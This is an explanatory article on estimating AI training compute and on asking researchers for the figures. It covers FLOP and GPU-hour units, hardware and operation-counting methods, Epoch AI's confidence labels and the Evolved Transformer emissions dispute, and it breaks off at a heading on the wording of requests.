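# Asking researchers for their training compute figures

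## Training compute and the gap in the published record

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model, which means adjusting its internal numbers (parameters) until it does its task well. Analysts collect these figures in databases and use them to forecast AI progress. Most papers that introduce a model do not state its training compute, so analysts usually infer it from what the paper discloses about the chips, the training time or the model's design. They can also ask the researchers who trained the model, as some analysts have done since at least 2018.

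### Units and terms

The usual unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for a large public database of AI models, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs each second. A chip running at 100 trillion FLOP/s performs 1,000 trillion (10¹⁵) FLOP in ten seconds. Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) compares a quantity of operations to a distance, which takes more or less time to travel depending on the vehicle.

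Researchers often report their usage in GPU-hours. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip used for most AI training, and GPU-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one ran. Four GPUs running for five days use 480 GPU-hours, although only 120 hours pass. An analyst who mistakes elapsed time for GPU-hours underestimates compute by a factor equal to the number of chips.

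A chip's top speed depends on the number format, which sets how precisely it stores each number. FP32 uses 32 bits per number and FP16 uses 16, and most AI chips work much faster in FP16. *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) averages the peak speeds of the hardware in papers from 2021 and gets about 65 trillion FLOP/s for FP32 and 366 trillion for FP16, so a wrong guess about the format can change an estimate of training compute more than fivefold.

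Chips in a training run don't sustain their peak speed, because they spend some of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs spread over many chips. At 40%, a chip with a peak of 100 trillion FLOP/s does 40 trillion useful operations a second.

Llama 2 70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, is documented unusually well, so its training compute can be estimated in two ways. Epoch AI lists 1,000 NVIDIA A100 chips and 1,728 hours of elapsed time, and Meta reported 1,720,320 GPU-hours. The A100's peak is about 312 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit format. At 40% utilization, Meta's GPU-hour figure gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. A separate calculation from the model's size and training data gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 9% more.

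All of these figures describe the final training run, the one that produced the released model. Project compute also includes trials, failures and tuning. If a team runs twenty trials of 10²⁰ FLOP each and then a final run of 10²¹ FLOP, its project compute is 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, three times the final run. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, recorded only final runs, noting that papers often leave out the repeated runs used for tuning. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) followed a different rule, so analysts using the two rules can record different totals for the same paper. For the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, its estimate covers every model trained for the original paper, including variants built only to test the effect of a single component.

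Final training runs can be a small part of a commercial developer's research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated their share of that spending at OpenAI (9.6%) and at the Chinese companies Z.ai (12.3%) and MiniMax (22.6%). These are shares of company-wide spending, and the shares of FLOP may differ because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

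### Why forecasters want the figure

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) argues that progress in AI comes from better algorithms, more data and more compute, and that compute is by far the easiest of these to count. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, who wrote it, measured the compute used to train a single model rather than the speed of one chip or the capacity of the largest data center, because they thought this figure was the most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are.

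Statistical evidence supports a link between training compute and capability, though the fit is loose. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) compared models' scores on standard tests with the computing power used to train them. On five of the six tests they analyzed this way, computing power explained between 29% and 68% of the variance in performance. On the sixth, English-to-German translation, the models varied too little in computing power to show a pattern.

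Analysts can also use training compute to estimate cost. They divide the total by the number of operations a chip completes in an hour, then multiply by the chip's hourly price. Epoch AI estimates the compute cost of Llama 2 70B at about $1.1 million in 2023 dollars, using a method that counts energy and wear on the hardware.

Training compute has also grown steadily enough for forecasters to extend the trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that training compute for the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold per year since 2010. It also projects that, if trends in AI supercomputers continue, the leading one in 2030 will have two million chips, a hardware cost of $200 billion and a power demand of 9 gigawatts. Epoch AI has projected that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. Some regulatory frameworks use compute thresholds like this to decide which models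 they cover, so these projections can help estimate how many models a rule would cover.

### What papers leave out

Thompson and colleagues made an early measurement of the gap. They searched for papers on nine benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and checked the papers by hand for two kinds of information. The first was the number of operations in a single pass through the network, which measures the computation needed to run the model once but not how long it was trained. The second was the "hardware burden", the number of processors multiplied by their speed and by the training time. Hardware burden is close to training compute but doesn't account for utilization.

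A search for WMT 2014 English to French, a machine translation benchmark, found 184 papers, which yielded 33 models. Nine models had enough information to calculate the operations per pass, and 13 had enough to calculate the hardware burden. Four of these had enough for both, so 15 of the 33 had enough for neither. A search by task and benchmark presumably also returns papers with no new result to extract, so the drop from 184 papers to 33 models does not by itself measure how much compute data is missing.

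| Benchmark | Papers found | Models | With operations per pass | With hardware burden | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (image classification) | 127 | 166 | 62 | 43 | 35 |
| CIFAR-10 (image classification) | 72 | 91 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 72 | 66 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MS COCO (object detection) | 210 | 95 | 27 | 33 | 11 |
| CoNLL 2003 (finding names in text) | 227 | 40 | 5 | 13 | 3 |
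| WMT 2014 English to French | 184 | 33 | 9 | 13 | 4 |
| WMT 2014 English to German | 184 | 42 | 4 | 13 | 2 |
| SQuAD 1.1 (question answering) | 141 | 60 | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| Switchboard Hub500 (speech recognition) | 88 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

In total, 137 of the 609 entries, a little over a fifth, had a usable hardware burden, though one model can appear under several benchmarks. That count includes entries whose papers named a chip but not its speed, which Thompson and colleagues looked up in manufacturers' specifications or public sources such as Wikipedia. They dropped CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and speech recognition from their trend analysis because too few papers gave computational details. The figures reflect reporting habits up to 2020 and are now of historical interest.

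Epoch AI's database gives a more recent picture. It began as the dataset for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras*, which covered 123 systems. It has since grown to 3,731 models, with the following coverage according to Epoch AI:

| Field | Models with an entry | Share of database |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Chip type | 1,199 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
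| Elapsed training time | 558 | 15% |
| Utilization | 63 | 2% |

The 38% for training compute includes both totals that developers reported and totals that Epoch's staff calculated, so developers reported the figure for a smaller share. An empty field does not prove that a paper gave no information about compute. The database includes many minor models, and fewer than a third of its entries meet Epoch's criteria for notability, such as a record benchmark score or more than 1,000 citations, so some fields may be blank because nobody has yet worked out the figure.

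Developers less often report the details an analyst needs to calculate compute from hardware. An analyst who knows the chip still needs either the number of chips and the training time or the total GPU-hours, and almost always has to assume the utilization. Sevilla and colleagues noted in their estimation guide that authors omit even the GPU model "in more cases than one might expect", and recommended substituting the average speed of GPUs in papers from the same year.

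The gap extends to the largest models, which matter most to forecasts of the frontier. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) identified 81 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, and another 86 that might have passed that threshold but lacked confirmed training details. Epoch AI bases its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 on secondhand reports about hardware and training duration. It generally classes such estimates as "Speculative", meaning the true value may be about 30 times higher or lower. For some other large models, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. These estimates cannot be used to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores, and Epoch AI advises users to exclude them from that kind of analysis.

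### The proposal to ask

The team that trained a model will normally know, or be able to look up, which chips it used, how many, and for how long. Asking for these facts differs from the better-known practice of surveying AI researchers for their opinions. *Transformative AI and Compute* cites one such survey, the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which asked leading researchers how AI would have advanced without the same growth in various inputs, and reports a median answer of 50% for the falling cost of computing. Nobody can look up the answer to such a question, so the survey is useful for the range of informed judgments it collects. A question about training compute concerns a past event, so the answer has to come from someone with access to the records, and one such person is enough.

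OpenAI's 2018 analysis already relied on contact with authors. Amodei and Hernandez estimated each system's compute from its design or GPU time, aiming to be right within a factor of two or three, and in most cases "also confirmed with the authors". They normally assumed 33% GPU utilization, but used better information where they had it, for instance from a conversation with an author. They also found that some authors could not disclose the missing details publicly. Asking was feasible at a small scale, but they did not publish how many authors they contacted or how often a reply changed an estimate, so it is unclear how much asking improved the data.

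Heim's 2021 series used a dataset of 57 models. He warned that most publications do not disclose the compute they used and that the entries were best guesses by his group or others. In a forum comment on the series, he wrote that the group was gathering more data by asking researchers directly, with a next target of 100. He did not specify whether he meant 100 researchers, models or usable replies.

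No published result of that round is known. One would most likely have appeared in the 2022 paper on three eras of compute, which Heim wrote with Jaime Sevilla and others. In the appendices, they explain how they chose models and state that they used OpenAI's techniques to estimate training compute when a paper did not share it. When they calculated uncertainty ranges, they multiplied each estimate by a random number between one half and two to allow for error. They gave no count of researchers contacted and no response rate, and did not mark any figures as coming from authors. They did attach their reasoning for each estimate to the relevant cell of the dataset, so individual replies may have entered the data without anyone counting them. The round may also never have taken place.

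The group invited corrections and reported that few had come in since it made the dataset public. That is weak evidence that the estimates were right, because researchers cannot correct an entry they have never seen. In one small case described in their estimation guide, Sevilla and colleagues asked a couple of PhD students directly how they set up their training runs. Most had made no active effort to optimize them, which the group took as a reason to assume the software's default number format when a paper does not name one.

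Later analysts have written to authors for particular values. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which estimates how much compute researchers used to develop new techniques, drew some of its figures from personal correspondence with the original papers' authors.

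## How compute is inferred from a paper, and where errors enter

Analysts infer training compute from a paper in two main ways. The hardware method starts from the chips used and how long they ran. Operation counting starts from the model's design and how much data it trained on. Sevilla and colleagues credit Amodei and Hernandez with introducing both methods in OpenAI's 2018 analysis. When a developer discloses too little for either, analysts sometimes estimate compute from the model's test scores.

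### The hardware method

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × training time in seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Epoch AI uses ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI released in 2020, to illustrate how training compute is inferred from a paper. OpenAI reported that training one version took roughly 2,500 V100-days (the V100 is an NVIDIA chip). Epoch's staff had to supply the other figures needed to estimate the compute.

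| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type and chip-time | 2,500 V100-days, or 2.16 × 10⁸ chip-seconds | Reported by OpenAI |
| Number format | FP16 | Assumed, because a large company trained the model in 2020 |
| Peak speed | 125 trillion FLOP/s | Looked up for a V100 in FP16 |
| Utilization | 0.3 | Assumed |

The product is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. A utilization of 0.5, the top of Epoch's typical range, would raise it to 1.35 × 10²². The number format matters more. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for a week on one V100, but its paper doesn't report the format or whether training used the chip's specialized matrix units. Epoch estimates that these omissions make the compute figure uncertain by a factor of four. An error of that size in the ImageGPT estimate would lower it to about 2 × 10²¹.

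Utilization is the input that developers report least often. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, published figures that allow a check on the usual assumption. Most of the group worked at Google, and they measured the speed of Google's chips during five large workloads with an internal profiling tool. For OpenAI's GPT-3 they asked. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI told them that each V100 had sustained 24.6 trillion FLOP/s. Dividing each speed by the chip's peak gives the utilization. (A TPU, or tensor processing unit, is Google's own AI chip.)

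| Workload | Chip | Sustained speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Utilization | Estimate at an assumed 40%, relative to the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the Evolved Transformer | TPU v2 | 24.8 | 46 | 54% | 0.7 |
| T5 | TPU v3 | 45.6 | 123 | 37% | 1.1 |
| Meena | TPU v3 | 42.3 | 123 | 34% | 1.2 |
| GShard-600B | TPU v3 | 48.0 | 123 | 39% | 1.0 |
| Switch Transformer | TPU v3 | 34.4 | 123 | 28% | 1.4 |
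| GPT-3 | V100 | 24.6 | 125 | 20% | 2.0 |

Three of the six fall outside the 30 to 50% range, but assuming 40% for all six would never have been wrong by much more than a factor of two. Six workloads from two companies are a small sample, and all date from 2018 to 2020. GPT-3 is the closest comparison for ImageGPT, since OpenAI trained both on V100s at around the same time. At GPT-3's measured speed, 2,500 V100-days would give 5.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about two-thirds of Epoch's estimate.

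Papers often omit more than the utilization. If a paper does not name the chip, Epoch's staff may infer it from the institution and the year, for instance by assuming Google used the TPU generation of the time. If the chip-time is missing, they may estimate it from other public information or from typical training runs. To identify number formats, they rely partly on a language model that reads the sources and assigns a category. It chose the wrong category for 4% of the 192 models in their test. They also use the rule of thumb that models from before 2019 typically used FP32.

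### Operation counting

Operation counting requires no information about chips. A neural network processes an example by multiplying numbers by its parameters and adding up the results. This takes one multiplication and one addition per connection, so a forward pass requires about two FLOP per connection. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter and requires about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about six FLOP per connection for each example.

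In a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the number of connections is roughly the number of parameters. The data comes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. This gives the usual shortcut:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developers went through the data several times, each pass adds to the token count. For Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, the shortcut gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, the higher of the two estimates for that model.

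Epoch's staff prefer this method when they have enough information, because it does not require a guess about utilization. They also find it useful for older papers that do not describe the hardware. However, the analyst needs to know the amount of training data, which many developers do not disclose, and to read the model's design correctly. Some models divide their parameters into "experts" and use only a few experts for each token. Google's Switch Transformer has 1.5 trillion parameters but, according to Patterson and colleagues, uses about 0.1% of them on any one token. An analyst who put the full parameter count into the shortcut would overestimate its compute roughly a thousandfold.

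Analysts also have to decide what belongs in the total. Epoch AI includes the compute used to train any existing model that the developers built into the new one, but records fine-tuning, a later and usually shorter phase of training, in a separate column. A paper may report compute only for its own training run, so its figure can differ greatly from Epoch AI's even when both are correct.

### Four figures for the 2017 Transformer

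The original Transformer is a good test of the two methods because "Attention Is All You Need" reports the model's design, training schedule and hardware, as well as its own compute estimate. The larger of the paper's two main models, Transformer (Big), has 213 million parameters and was trained on eight NVIDIA P100 chips for three and a half days.

Epoch's staff counted the model's operations layer by layer and got 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP for one token's forward pass. Training took 300,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the parameters) with a batch of about 25,000 tokens at each, for a total of about 7.5 billion tokens. Multiplying the FLOP per token by the number of tokens, then by three to include the backward pass, gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

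Ashish Vaswani and his coauthors, who introduced the model in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), gave a figure of 2.3 × 10¹⁹, more than three times as high. They multiplied the number of chips by the training time and by an estimate of the speed each chip could sustain, 9.5 trillion FLOP/s:

8 chips × 302,400 seconds × 9.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s = 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That speed is close to the P100's peak in FP32, so the calculation amounts to assuming about 100% utilization. At 30% utilization, it gives 6.9 × 10¹⁸, almost exactly Epoch's count.

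The match is probably closer than it should be. Google staff measured a sustained speed of 6.7 trillion FLOP/s for the same model on P100s, about 70% of 9.5 trillion, so Patterson and colleagues list its training compute as 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At a utilization of 0.3, the chips would have run at less than half the measured speed.

Epoch's count is too low, which explains part of the remaining gap. The Transformer represents each token as a list of 1,024 numbers. Each "attention head", a component that relates tokens to one another, takes in the whole list, but Epoch's worked example uses an input size of 64 per head. Using 1,024 raises the total to about 9.3 × 10¹⁸, close to the 9.6 × 10¹⁸ that the shortcut gives. A utilization of 0.4 would then reconcile the total with the authors' figure. The rest of the gap between the count and Google's measurement may come from work that the formula leaves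 out. For example, programs often pad short sentences with blank tokens to make them the same length as longer ones, and chips process the blanks too.

| Calculation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Epoch's layer-by-layer count | 7.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Chip-time × speed measured by Google | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Chip-time × speed assumed by the authors | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

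The authors knew exactly which chips they had used and for how long, but their figure is still the highest of the four. They had no measurement of utilization, or at least did not use one, so they assumed a speed, as an outsider would.

### Estimating from benchmark scores

To estimate a model's undisclosed training compute from its benchmark scores, Epoch AI's staff use other models whose training compute is known. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve relating those models' scores to their compute, then read off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. Combining many benchmarks makes the result more reliable, and the staff test the curves by leaving out some of the data and checking whether the estimates hold up. They also consider what they know about the developer's computing resources.

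Developers learn to get better scores from the same compute, so this method overestimates the compute of a model that uses better training techniques than the comparison group. For leading language models of 2024, Epoch's staff therefore limited the comparison group to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. This reduces the problem but cannot remove it, because the efficiency of an undisclosed model is unknown.

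### Epoch's confidence labels

Epoch's staff give each estimate one of three labels. Each label stands for a 90% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value about nine times in ten.

| Label | Range around the estimate | Typical case | Range for an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times lower to 3 times higher | The developer reported the figure, or only the utilization is unknown | 2.7 × 10²¹ to 2.4 × 10²² |
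| Likely | 10 times lower to 10 times higher | Another input, such as the number format, is also uncertain | 8.1 × 10²⁰ to 8.1 × 10²² |
| Speculative | 31 times lower to 31 times higher | The hardware and training time are themselves guesses | 2.6 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²³ |

Each entry has one confidence label for its training compute, parameter count and dataset size, and the label reflects the least certain of the three. A model with a well-documented compute figure can therefore be labeled "Speculative" because its dataset size is uncertain.

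The measured utilizations support the "Confident" range when only utilization is missing, since the errors there stayed close to a factor of two. Epoch's guidance that a directly reported value leaves little room for error is more doubtful, because "Attention Is All You Need" reports a value about 3.3 times Epoch's count, slightly more than the "Confident" range allows.

The labels also depend on analysts' judgment of which inputs are missing and how far off each guess could be. An analyst who misunderstands what the researchers ran will not notice a missing input, and may give a badly wrong estimate a narrow range.

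### The Evolved Transformer dispute

A misunderstanding of this kind produced one of the most widely repeated figures about AI and the climate, an estimate of carbon emissions. Most of the error came from the calculation of chip-time on which the estimate depended.

In 2019 David So, Quoc Le and Chen Liang of Google published the Evolved Transformer, an improved version of the 2017 Transformer. They found it through neural architecture search, in which a program trains many candidate designs and keeps the most promising. They tried 15,000 candidates, using 979 million training steps in total.

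Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated the financial cost and environmental impact of training several well-known language models. The group, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had no access to Google's records, so it calculated the emissions from Google's architecture search using published figures. Transformer (Big) had taken 84 hours to complete 300,000 steps on eight P100s. At that rate, the search's 979 million steps would take 274,120 hours on eight P100s, or about 2.2 million GPU-hours. The group multiplied this by such a machine's power draw, added the average overhead of a data center, and applied the average emissions of US electricity. It arrived at 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent (284 metric tons), about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, fuel included.

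Patterson and colleagues, who included So, Le and Liang, the three researchers behind the search, put the actual emissions at 3.2 metric tons, 88 times lower. They traced most of the difference to model size. To save time and money, So, Le and Liang had run the search on a small stand-in for the real task and scaled up only the best designs. Their candidates were comparable to Transformer (Base) rather than the larger Transformer (Big), which cut the compute per step by a factor of 2.3. Processing 4,096 tokens per step instead of 32,768 cut it by another factor of eight, for a combined factor of about 18.7. The rest of the difference came from the equipment and the building.

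| Source of the overestimate | Assumed in 2019 | Actual | Factor | Affects training compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the candidate models | Transformer (Big) | Transformer (Base) | 2.3 | Yes |
| Tokens per step | 32,768 | 4,096 | 8 | Yes |
| Energy efficiency of the chips | P100 | TPU v2 | 3.3 | No |
| Data center overhead | 58% | 10% | 1.4 | No |
| Emissions per unit of electricity | US average | Google's Georgia site | About 1 | No |
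| All together | | | 88 | |

Only the factor of 18.7 concerns the number of operations. More efficient chips and a better-run data center reduce the energy needed for each operation. At the speed Google measured for a P100, 2.2 million GPU-hours would amount to about 5.3 × 10²² FLOP, while Google's figure for the search is 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The part that concerns compute did not require Google's internal records. Strubell and colleagues had also calculated TPU-hours from So, Le and Liang's report that their base model took ten hours to complete 300,000 steps on a TPU v2. They got 32,623 TPU-hours, and Google later reported 32,633. (The division gives 32,633, so the 2019 figure seems to have one wrong digit.) Strubell and colleagues printed their TPU figure beside the P100 figure but calculated emissions only for the P100s, because Google had not published how much power its TPUs drew.

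Comparing the two lines could have exposed the mistake. They describe the same search, but the P100 line has 67 times as many chip-hours as the TPU v2 line. Patterson and colleagues found a TPU v2 only 4.3 times as fast as a P100 on Transformer (Big). An outsider could have made a good estimate of the compute from the TPU-hours. Multiplying them by the TPU v2's peak speed and a utilization of 30 to 50% gives 1.6 to 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, within a factor of two of Google's figure.

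It is not clear whether anyone asked the search's authors in 2019. Strubell and colleagues mention no contact with them, though a footnote elsewhere in the same paper credits the training time and hardware of OpenAI's GPT-2 to "the authors on Reddit". In *Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning*, a set of slides about the episode, Patterson (2022) suggested, "Check your results with original authors before publishing?" This hints that nobody had checked, but does not establish it. Google's group did consult Strubell and colleagues before publishing its correction. In the acknowledgments, the group thanked Strubell for several suggestions, and Ganesh and McCallum for feedback.

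Strubell later replied on Twitter, accepting that Google's numbers were "technically more correct" but attributing this mainly to proprietary information, such as the carbon intensity of Google's data centers. Strubell defended the original estimate as reasonable given what was available in 2019. Strubell also objected to senior Google researchers repeatedly bringing up an error made by someone who was a graduate student at the time, and argued that the attention to an old estimate distracted from newer and larger models.

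Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, likewise called the faulty estimate understandable given the lack of access to internal information. That lack of access explains the smaller part of the error, a factor of 4.7, better than the larger part, which concerned the size of the candidate models. Their size was in the published paper, although the Google group conceded that the details were scattered over several subsections and hard to piece together. A reader who did not suspect a problem had little reason to look for them.

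Other researchers then made a second mistake with the same number, confusing project compute, which covered the whole search, with the compute for the final training run of the model it found. Patterson and colleagues name *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, by Thompson and colleagues, as one of the papers that did this. A medium-sized Evolved Transformer takes about 120 TPU-hours to train, or 1.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The search used about 280 times as much. Because the two mistakes multiply, someone who entered 2.2 million P100-hours as the model's training compute would overestimate it by a factor of about 5,000.

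The comparison with cars spread further. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell coauthored, traces how it reached the press through a widely shared tweet and came to represent the emissions from training AI models in general. Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use in April 2025 and found that 9% still repeated the comparison. The paper discusses the number's loss of context but not the size of the candidate models. It also notes that some recent models exceed the 2019 estimate. Meta reported 11,390 metric tons for its Llama 3 family, 40 times that estimate.

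### Which errors an author's answer would remove

Asking researchers is most useful for correcting misunderstandings of what they did. Le and Liang could have said in one sentence that they had searched with small models, which would have removed an error of a factor of 18.7. But an analyst would have had to ask the right question, because a request for the number of training steps would have produced the same 979 million.

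Missing inputs usually cause smaller errors when the procedure is clear. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of training emissions, tested this by hiding known information about models and estimating it from industry or regional averages. With some of the information hidden, 90% of the estimates were within a factor of about 1.2, and with most of it hidden, within a factor of about two. Patterson and colleagues found that an online emissions calculator gave results from about half to 1.6 times the values they measured. Both tests concern carbon rather than FLOP, and the first could use only models whose developers had disclosed the details. Neither test could detect the kind of misunderstanding that affected estimates for the Evolved Transformer, because the testers knew what each training run had involved.

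An answer could improve the estimate much more for a model that Epoch labels "Speculative". The chip type and total chip-time would replace the two most uncertain guesses, and knowing the number format could change the estimate by up to a factor of four on a V100. With those three facts, the uncertainty would shrink from a factor of 31 in either direction to a factor of about three.

A team's answer about utilization is only as accurate as its records. OpenAI could give Patterson's group a measured speed for GPT-3, which showed that the usual assumption of 40% utilization would have doubled the compute estimate. "Attention Is All You Need" used an assumed speed, and asking for its total would only have returned the published 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Its chip-hours were more reliable than the total calculated from them.

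Even honest answers may not be comparable, because researchers define training compute differently. One researcher may count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation instead of two. Another may include failed runs, or leave out the compute used to train an existing model that the team built on. The analyst has to specify what to count when asking the question, or ask for the underlying quantities and do the calculation.

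Outsiders also can't always check the answers they receive. An analyst can compare an answer about a final training run with an operation count if the model's size and training data are public. Researchers seldom publish enough about trials and tuning to allow the same check. Patterson and colleagues expected that nobody would be able to verify what papers report about this preliminary work, and suggested that researchers might instead develop rules of thumb for estimating the total from the final run.

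## What to ask a research team, and how an answer becomes a compute figure

### Choosing the models and the person to ask

Which models to ask about depends on what the analyst wants to learn. To improve a database, an analyst can start with entries that are both uncertain and important to the trend, such as record-setting models that Epoch AI labels "Speculative". To find out how far inferred figures usually are from the truth, the analyst needs a random sample, because the most doubtful entries probably have larger errors than average. Asking about a few models with reliable operation counts also helps, because the analyst can check the replies against those counts.

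Two academic groups have asked large numbers of authors about their hardware. For *Counting Carbon*, Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia (2023) sampled 500 papers from Thompson and colleagues' dataset, spread equally over five tasks and published from 2012 to 2021, and wrote to the first author of each. For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) recruited authors through university mailing lists and social media, and gave each respondent a $20 gift card. A fixed list like the first group's lets an analyst count the authors who do not answer and compare their papers with the rest, which open recruitment does not allow because nobody knows how many people saw the request and ignored it.

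Both groups contacted first authors. On a small academic paper, the first author has usually done most of the work and probably launched the training run. On a company paper with dozens of authors, an engineer further down the list may know more about the cluster. Some papers describe what each author contributed, which helps an analyst find the right person. A senior contact may be better able to approve disclosure. For GPT-3, Patterson's group contacted Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist.

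### Deciding what to count

Before writing to a research team, the analyst has to decide what the compute total includes. In the opinion article *Please Report Your Compute* (2023), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues recommend the final training run as the main figure. They say that also reporting earlier experiments and tuning would be more rigorous but harder. Asking separately about trials and failures gives some idea of the project's compute and keeps it out of the final-run figure.

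The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, also recommends excluding discarded versions of a model, on the grounds that the final model does not explicitly include information from them. But developers learn from discarded versions which design to use, so this argument suits a measure of the final model better than a measure of the compute used to develop it.

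The Forum also excludes recomputation. To save memory, a training program can discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. If it recalculates all of them, the chips perform about eight FLOP per parameter for each token instead of six. A count of everything the chips did would be a third higher than the usual shortcut gives, although the model would be the same.

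Reused models can make a much larger difference. Suppose a team fine-tunes Llama 2 70B on 10 million tokens. The shortcut gives about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the team's own work, but training Llama 2 70B took about 200,000 times as much. Under Epoch AI's rules, the larger amount counts toward the new model's training compute. The team may not know how much compute Meta used, so the analyst should ask which model the team started from and look up its training compute.

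Rules also differ on synthetic data, training material that another model has generated. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates, with specific exceptions. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission's own guidelines count synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as pretraining, the initial and usually longest phase of training. A developer who follows these guidelines could give a higher total than one who counts only the final training run.

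| Item | Existing rules | What to ask the team |
|---|---|---|
| Trials, failures and tuning | The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded versions | A rough total, separate from the final run |
| Existing model used as a starting point | Epoch AI includes its compute | The model's name and version |
| Fine-tuning | Epoch AI records it separately; the EU guidelines include it | GPU-hours for each stage |
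| Synthetic data | The EU guidelines include its generation | Which model generated it, and how many tokens |
| Recomputation to save memory | The Frontier Model Forum excludes it | Whether the run used it |

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Many recent language models go through reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model generates attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempts more likely. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only company with a specialized reasoning model that had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute allocation. Outsiders therefore had little information for calculating how much compute most of the other companies had used.

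The usual shortcut of six FLOP per parameter per token covers only part of this process. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives a fuller formula for GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method:

reinforcement learning compute ≈ 10 × parameters × generated tokens

Generating a token takes two FLOP per parameter, and updating the model takes six. Running a reference model, a fixed copy used to keep the new model from drifting too far, takes another two. The multiplier is therefore ten with a reference model and eight without one. For a model with 7 billion parameters that generates a billion tokens, a multiplier of ten gives 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If another model of the same size reads every token once to score it, that adds 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

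Training software may not report all of these parts. VERL, a framework for reinforcement learning, reports utilization only for parameter updates. *Planner-R1* (2025) uses that figure to calculate training FLOP and notes that the result excludes generation and the reference model. In the 7-billion-parameter example, this method would give 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 60% of the full formula's total.

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, argue that even a complete total is too vague without the FLOP used for generation, updates and scoring. In their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best results came from spending about 72% of compute on updates when simple rules did the scoring, but about 44% when a separate model did. They tested one model family on only mathematical tasks, so the percentages may not apply to other models or tasks. An analyst who only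 wants a compute trend can use the total, but the breakdown helps show whether the team left something out of it.

An analyst also needs GPU-hours broken down by stage, because chips spend much of reinforcement learning generating text, which uses them less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% utilization for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they give 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. An analyst who applied a pretraining utilization to all of a team's GPU-hours could overestimate the reinforcement learning compute several-fold.

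*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) comes close to the answer an analyst would want. It lists about 35,100 GPU-hours for continued pretraining on NVIDIA H200 chips, 17,205 for fine-tuning on examples and 763 for the released reinforcement learning run. It also names what the figures exclude, such as discarded runs, retries and tests. However, one pretraining entry covers all the time the team had the cluster, including startup and recovery. Continued pretraining also starts from an existing model, so an analyst who follows Epoch's rules has to add that model's compute.

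### The wording of two requests

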